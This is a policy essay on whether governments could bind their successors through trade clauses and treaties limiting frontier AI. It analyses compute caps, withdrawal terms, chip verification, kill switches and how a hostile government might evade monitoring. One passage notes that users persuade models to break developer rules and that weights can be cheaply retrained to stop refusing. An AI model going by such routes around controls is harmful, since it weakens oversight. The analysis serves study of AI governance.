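The clause may also matter less for frontier AI than for ordinary software. A large model's behavior depends mainly on its weights, billions of numbers that it acquires in training and that programmers do not write. Weights probably do not count as source code, though a company might argue that they form part of an algorithm. Regulators can learn a good deal by testing a finished model from the outside, but they would have more trouble inspecting the code that controls training.

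Some governments have decided they want more freedom to regulate technology. In October 2023, days before Biden signed his executive order on AI, his trade representative, Katherine Tai, withdrew American support for a source-code rule in talks at the World Trade Organization. Her office said Congress needed room to decide how to regulate technology companies. Ron Wyden, the Democratic chair of the Senate Finance Committee, called the decision a win for China. The withdrawal didn't change existing agreements, so the source-code clause that Trump's first administration had negotiated in the USMCA stayed in force under a government that no longer wanted to promote it.

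That does not show that Trump's negotiators were thinking of their successors, because American trade officials pursued source-code clauses mainly to stop foreign governments from demanding American companies' secrets. Article 19.17 of the same agreement comes closer to lock-in. It says that, when deciding who is liable for harm, a government may not treat an online service as the author of what its users post. This copies a US statute, Section 230. In 2019 the senior Democrat and the senior Republican on the House committee responsible for that statute asked for the clause to be left out because Congress was reconsidering the law. Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, also tried to remove it, but it stayed. It is unsettled whether the clause would protect a company whose AI model writes something harmful, since the model's words are not simply a user's post.

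In this case, the people who expected to be bound complained, whereas no such complaints can be found about any of the AI agreements. The clause would still restrain Congress only weakly. American courts would apply a later statute that conflicted with it, and Canada and Mexico would have little reason to bring a case to defend the legal immunity of American companies. But if Canada or Mexico tightened its own rules on source code or liability, most of the companies affected would be American, so the United States would have a reason to object and could use tariffs to press its objection.

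## Could the wish to bind successors produce a treaty limiting frontier AI?

No international agreement in force limits how powerful an AI system a company may build. Researchers have drafted treaties that would, and the drafts differ a good deal in how easily a later government could escape the limit.

### What the proposals would fix in place

The strictest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that fears superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every mental task) could wipe out humanity. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence. Members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor any above 10²². The upper limit is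 a hundredth of the reporting threshold in Biden's order, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had already exceeded that limit with a model released in January 2025. Members would also ban research that makes training more efficient. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored building.

The agreement would have no end date. A member could leave by citing "extraordinary events", as under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. After it left, the remaining members could still sabotage or bomb its data centres if they had credible evidence that it was building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say these exit terms go further than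 any they could readily find in earlier treaties.

The exit terms would let a president who wanted to resume the race leave, but only without the chips needed to run it. But a government that leaves in order to build powerful AI has a strong reason to keep its chips. China is the only other member likely to be strong enough to force the United States to give them up, and trying could start a nuclear war. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their exit terms would therefore bind a small country much more firmly than the United States or China, the two countries that matter most.

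A milder proposal would let development continue if it passed safety checks. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) calls for national AI safety institutes to set a computing threshold and audit every model above it during development. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, its government would have to make the developer pause.

The proposal has no terms on duration or withdrawal. If a treaty left them out, the Vienna Convention's strict default rule on withdrawal would apply. But a hostile successor might be able to undermine the treaty without withdrawing from it. For security reasons, an institute may be able to carry out the most searching tests only on models developed in its own country, so American officials would judge American companies. A new president could appoint a director of the American institute who never found a risk unacceptable.

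Finke focuses on how a limit should end. He examined eight earlier agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found that none set specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mainly dealt with members that wanted to leave early. He recommends a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions under which members could safely relax it. If members had not accepted those conditions by the end of the five years, they could agree to a two-year extension or let the treaty end.

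Under Finke's plan, a member could also leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long. If a country outside the treaty began building one, members would need to be free to respond before it was finished. But a president who took office on 20 January could use the same clause to leave the treaty by late May. Even a president who stayed in could refuse the extension, since any five-year period includes at least one American inauguration. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

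### How much would the wish to bind successors add?

Harstad and Kessler's model suggests that the answer depends on how the harm would be distributed among countries. If a catastrophe would harm every country equally, the wish to bind successors would not lead more countries to join a treaty whose obligations grow with its membership, and the treaty would still have at most three members.

Suppose that reckless AI development in one country causes an expected harm of 100 at home. Of this, 80 is local harm, such as lost jobs, fraud and intrusive policing, and each other country suffers the remaining 20, so the spillover ratio is 0.2. If governments count 80 per cent of the cost of future restraint (a β of 0.8), the limit rises to five countries. With the same β, a fourth country would join only if at least about two thirds of the harm were local.

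The treaties researchers have proposed mainly target harm that crosses borders. A government can deal with much of the local harm through its own laws. The more a treaty focuses on the gravest frontier risks, the less the wish to bind successors is likely to add to governments' reasons for joining it.

A cap on training differs in that it stays the same however many countries join. In the model, every country may join such a fixed-duty treaty even at a spillover ratio of 1, but only if the duty is modest. Suppose a government would cut dangerous training by 20 per cent without a treaty. With a β of 0.8, it would accept a duty to cut training by at most 30 per cent, or 1.5 times its own cut. It would accept a complete halt, which is five times its own cut, only if β were one third or lower. The wish to bind successors might therefore support a cap slightly tighter than governments already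 wanted, but it is unlikely to support a halt.

These figures are only a rough guide, because Harstad and Kessler's model does not describe a race. A country that keeps training AI while its rival stops might gain power over that rival, so the rival's restraint becomes a reason to stay out of a treaty. A country that stays out of a pollution treaty benefits from its neighbours' cuts but gains no power over them. The model also assumes that successors share the goal and merely put off the effort, whereas a new president might think the danger is imaginary. It also treats harm as building up gradually, while a single reckless developer might cause a catastrophe alone.

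The race also makes who joins a treaty more important than how many join. The United States and China are home to most frontier developers, so a treaty between them could cover most of the danger at first. Scher and colleagues estimate that it would hold for perhaps two years before developers elsewhere caught up with today's frontier. They think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone.

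### One country has elections and the other does not

An American government always faces a presidential election within four years. Xi Jinping has led China since 2012 and faces no competitive election. In the earlier inequality, r may therefore be high in Washington and is low in Beijing, so the wish to bind successors could give an American president a reason to sign a treaty but would give Xi very little reason to do so.

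Xi would have a different reason to want strong terms, since they would also protect China from the next American president. Iran wanted the same protection in 2021. American negotiators would ask what would hold China to the treaty, since its courts and newspapers could not. The research on alliances also suggests that a new Chinese leader with different supporters might abandon the treaty, and nobody knows who will follow Xi.

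The US Senate's two-thirds rule is another difficulty. Neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s, so a president can ratify a treaty only with votes from the other party. If many of that party's senators support the treaty, its next president is less likely to want to leave, and lock-in is less necessary. Opinion can still change after the vote, as it did on the 1992 climate convention. But a president has the most reason to seek lock-in when the other party is hostile to the treaty, and then the treaty cannot get the votes it needs.

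An agreement that Congress approved by ordinary majorities would be easier to adopt over the other party's objections.

### Companies that lose and rules that age

AI developers and chipmakers would lose a lot of money under a strict limit, but they would not necessarily oppose it, because a company that wants to slow down may be afraid to do so alone. Finke reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two leading developers, said at the World Economic Forum in 2026 that they favoured a slower pace but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible. A company might therefore support a limit if it believed the limit would also bind its competitors, particularly the Chinese ones.

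That support could fade once the limit began to constrain developers. Finke expects them to work hard to meet whatever conditions would relax the limit, whether or not doing so made AI safer. If they thought a treaty was about to lapse, they could spend its last year preparing to train larger models. Few organised groups would have an equally strong interest in defending the treaty. People whom it had saved from a catastrophe would never know it, whereas Mexican exporters could see what they gained from NAFTA.

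A hostile government could also weaken the limit by not lowering it. According to a historical estimate that Scher and colleagues use, better methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. If that continued for a four-year presidential term, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations at the end would be as capable as one trained with 81 times as many at the start. To keep the same cap on ability, members would have to lower the threshold to about 1.2 × 10²² operations by the end of the term.

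Scher and colleagues propose the ban on research partly to stop this erosion, but expect some progress to continue anyway. Their draft lets a technical body adjust the threshold, subject to a veto by an executive council that would include the United States and China. Major amendments need the whole council's agreement. That requirement would stop one hostile government from loosening the main terms, but would also let it block any amendment needed to keep them effective. Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal to revise thresholds every couple of months, which would give a hostile government many chances to obstruct.

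### Could the two countries check on each other?

Opponents of a deal with China object that the two governments do not trust each other and that neither can reliably verify what the other is doing. Supporters mostly agree that trust is lacking. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips, so their plan relies on verification rather than trust.

They argue that inspectors could verify compliance by monitoring hardware, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Investigators could compare sales records with the chips each country declared, look for data centres that use unusual amounts of electricity, and demand inspections of suspicious sites. Inspectors could also limit what declared chips can do. With the methods of 2025, chips need much faster connections to train a model than to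 run one, so a data centre with slow cables could serve customers but not train a large model.

Remote monitoring is the weak point. Scher and colleagues think that chip owners could exploit flaws in current technology, so for now inspectors would have to stay on site or the chips would have to be switched off. Checking that nobody is using an existing model for forbidden research is also harder than checking that nobody is training a new one. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think existing models were obviously good enough at research for this to matter much. Models have improved considerably since, so a treaty signed in late 2026 would probably have to cover their use as well as their training.

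| Mechanism | Status |
|---|---|
| Satellite images, electricity use and customs records | Governments have these tools, but no AI treaty uses them |
| Resident inspectors, cameras and seals | Routine at nuclear sites, but no treaty applies them to AI chips |
| Safety tests by government institutes | In use, under voluntary arrangements |
| Security processors in chips | On sale, but mostly for commercial purposes |
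| Processors that prove or enforce compliance with a treaty | Proposal |
| Shared kill switches and operating licences | Proposal |
| Chips held in another country as a guarantee | Proposal |
| AI agents that follow treaties | Proposal; current training cannot guarantee it |

Inspectors visiting a data centre might also learn military or commercial secrets, a problem that nearly prevented the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Scher and colleagues would allow lighter monitoring of military and intelligence sites, but those are the places where a rival would most expect to find a secret project.

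Special hardware might ease this conflict. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie 2025), the last of three reports commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, describes a tamper-resistant processor that would sit beside an AI chip and certify facts about the chip's work, such as the size of a training run. The owner would know exactly what it was disclosing and would not have to open its files. Rival countries could each supply some of the security components, so neither would have to trust the other's.

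Neutral inspectors would then test a random sample. If a government slipped 1,000 sabotaged chips into production and inspectors tested one chip in every thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. But the processors do not yet exist in the form a treaty would need, and their designers have said that developing them could take several years.

### Would a sceptical successor keep the agreement?

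Even perfect verification only detects violations. Whether a government would break an agreement depends on what it thinks it could gain. Aarne and Petrie modelled this for two rivals and found that both might keep an agreement if each valued winning the race at about 1.5 times the present balance of power, if breaking the agreement first gave no more than a 75 per cent chance of winning, and if each saw at least a 10 per cent chance that the race would end in disaster for both.

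An example with invented numbers shows why a change of government matters. Suppose a government values the present balance at 100, victory at 150, defeat at 0 and catastrophe at −100. It believes that breaking the agreement carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and, if catastrophe is avoided, a 75 per cent chance of victory. Breaking the agreement is then worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 150 − 0.1 × 100, or about 91, which is less than the 100 it gets by complying. Its successor has the same ambitions but puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent. Breaking the agreement is now worth about 110, so the successor leaves.

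Fast detection could keep even the sceptical government in the agreement. If the rival noticed the breach at once and resumed its own training, the chance of winning by moving first might fall to 60 per cent. Breaking the agreement would then be worth only about 88 to the sceptical government. This is perhaps verification's most useful contribution to lock-in, because a successor that doubted the danger would still have reason to keep the limit if it thought it might lose the race, but a government confident of winning would still leave.

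China also worries that the United States might win the race and use its power to threaten China's survival. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how an American government could convince rivals that it would not do this. One problem, which they call a "type shift", is that leaders and their aims change, so a rival may believe today's president and still doubt the next one. Another is that powerful AI might make the United States so rich and strong that penalties that look severe today would no longer matter.

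Some sacrifices would not help. If the United States suffered the same loss whether or not it later attacked, a government planning to attack would accept that loss too, to keep its rivals calm in the meantime. Patell and Guest find penalties that fall only on a government that breaks its word more promising. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it had little control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if a later president broke the promise. But a president with powerful enough weapons might be able to take them back by force.

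Patell and Guest conclude that the United States would find it very hard to prove it will show restraint if everyone is certain that it will gain overwhelming power. This becomes easier if China doubts that such power is possible, or that Americans would want to use it, because China then needs less reassurance. They discuss how a country uses powerful AI rather than whether it builds it, but a treaty limiting development would face the same doubt about whether the next president would keep the commitment.

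They also suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out for developers how a model should behave. They compare this to a proposal by Maas and Olasunkanmi for AI agents that follow treaties. If this worked, a hostile successor's own AI agents would refuse orders to break the agreement. It would not work reliably at present, because users often persuade models to do things their developers have forbidden, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply train it to stop refusing. A new government with access to the weights could therefore soon train its AI agents to ignore the treaty.

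### What would happen after a hostile election?

A government could begin with domestic law. A US statute might require developers to register their chips, report large training runs and submit models for testing. It would bind American companies and, to some extent, the president. A new president could not revoke it on the first day in office, the way Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Repeal would have to pass both houses of Congress, and would usually need 60 votes in the Senate. A hostile president could still appoint officials who did not enforce the law, or ask Congress to cut their budget.

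The statute would not limit China. Congress could make the strictest limits depend on China having similar ones, but someone would have to judge whether it did, and a president opposed to the limits would want to make that judgment. A domestic law would make a later treaty easier to verify, because the United States has to know where its chips are before it can show China. If the law worked very well, though, an American government would have less need for a treaty to bind its successors, and the treaty's main purpose would be to bind China.

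A narrow reciprocal treaty would bind both states but require less of them. In one stage of Scher and colleagues' plan for building up to a full halt, the United States and China would notify each other before major training runs and exchange confidential lists of their most important AI systems and data centres each year. An American president hostile to the treaty could withdraw, or send late and incomplete notices, but would risk losing information about Chinese projects. Even a president who thought the talk of extinction absurd might want that information. The arrangement might therefore last, as India and Pakistan's exchange of lists of nuclear sites has. But it would provide very little protection, because neither country would have to reduce its AI training. It might even speed up the race if one side learned from the lists that it was falling behind.

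If a treaty has automatic reviews, whether its limit survives the election of a hostile government depends mostly on what happens when members cannot agree. Under Finke's plan the limit lapses, so a hostile successor can end it by refusing to extend it. A treaty could instead keep the limit until members agreed to change it, which would force that government to withdraw openly. It could also cut the threshold by two thirds every year unless members decided otherwise, to offset better training methods, so the policy would stay in place even if a successor did nothing.

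The same schedule would keep tightening the limit even if the danger turned out to be small, so it could bind successors to a mistaken policy. An independent panel of experts could decide when to relax the limit, but Finke thinks governments would be less willing to join a treaty that gave outsiders this power, so he would leave the decision to the members. That would let a well-informed successor correct a mistake, but a hostile one could also use this power to end a sound policy.

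Hardware could constrain a later government much more tightly. In one version of Aarne and Petrie's proposal, AI chips would block forbidden training and accept new rules only if all or most member states had signed them cryptographically. The chips would restrict governments as well as companies, and they would keep enforcing the old rules even if a newly elected government opposed to the treaty left it. To escape the rules, that government would have to break the chips' protections or make new chips without them. Making new chips would be slow, because no country can yet make frontier chips entirely by itself, and the delay would give other members time to react.

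This would lock in policy more firmly than a twenty-year survival clause, which lets a government change its policy if it pays compensation. Rodrik's objection to binding one's opponents therefore applies more strongly. A country that secretly found a way around the rules could also refuse to sign any changes to them and gain a military lead while other countries' chips were still restricted. Aarne and Petrie think that this possibility alone might make such an agreement unacceptable to major powers, and that an agreement based only on verification would probably be more stable.

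Kill switches raise the same fear more sharply. Scher and colleagues mention that American and Chinese officials could agree to install switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's large chip clusters. An American president would have few stronger ways to stop a successor from restarting the race, but the switches would work only by giving every future Chinese leader the power to shut down American data centres.
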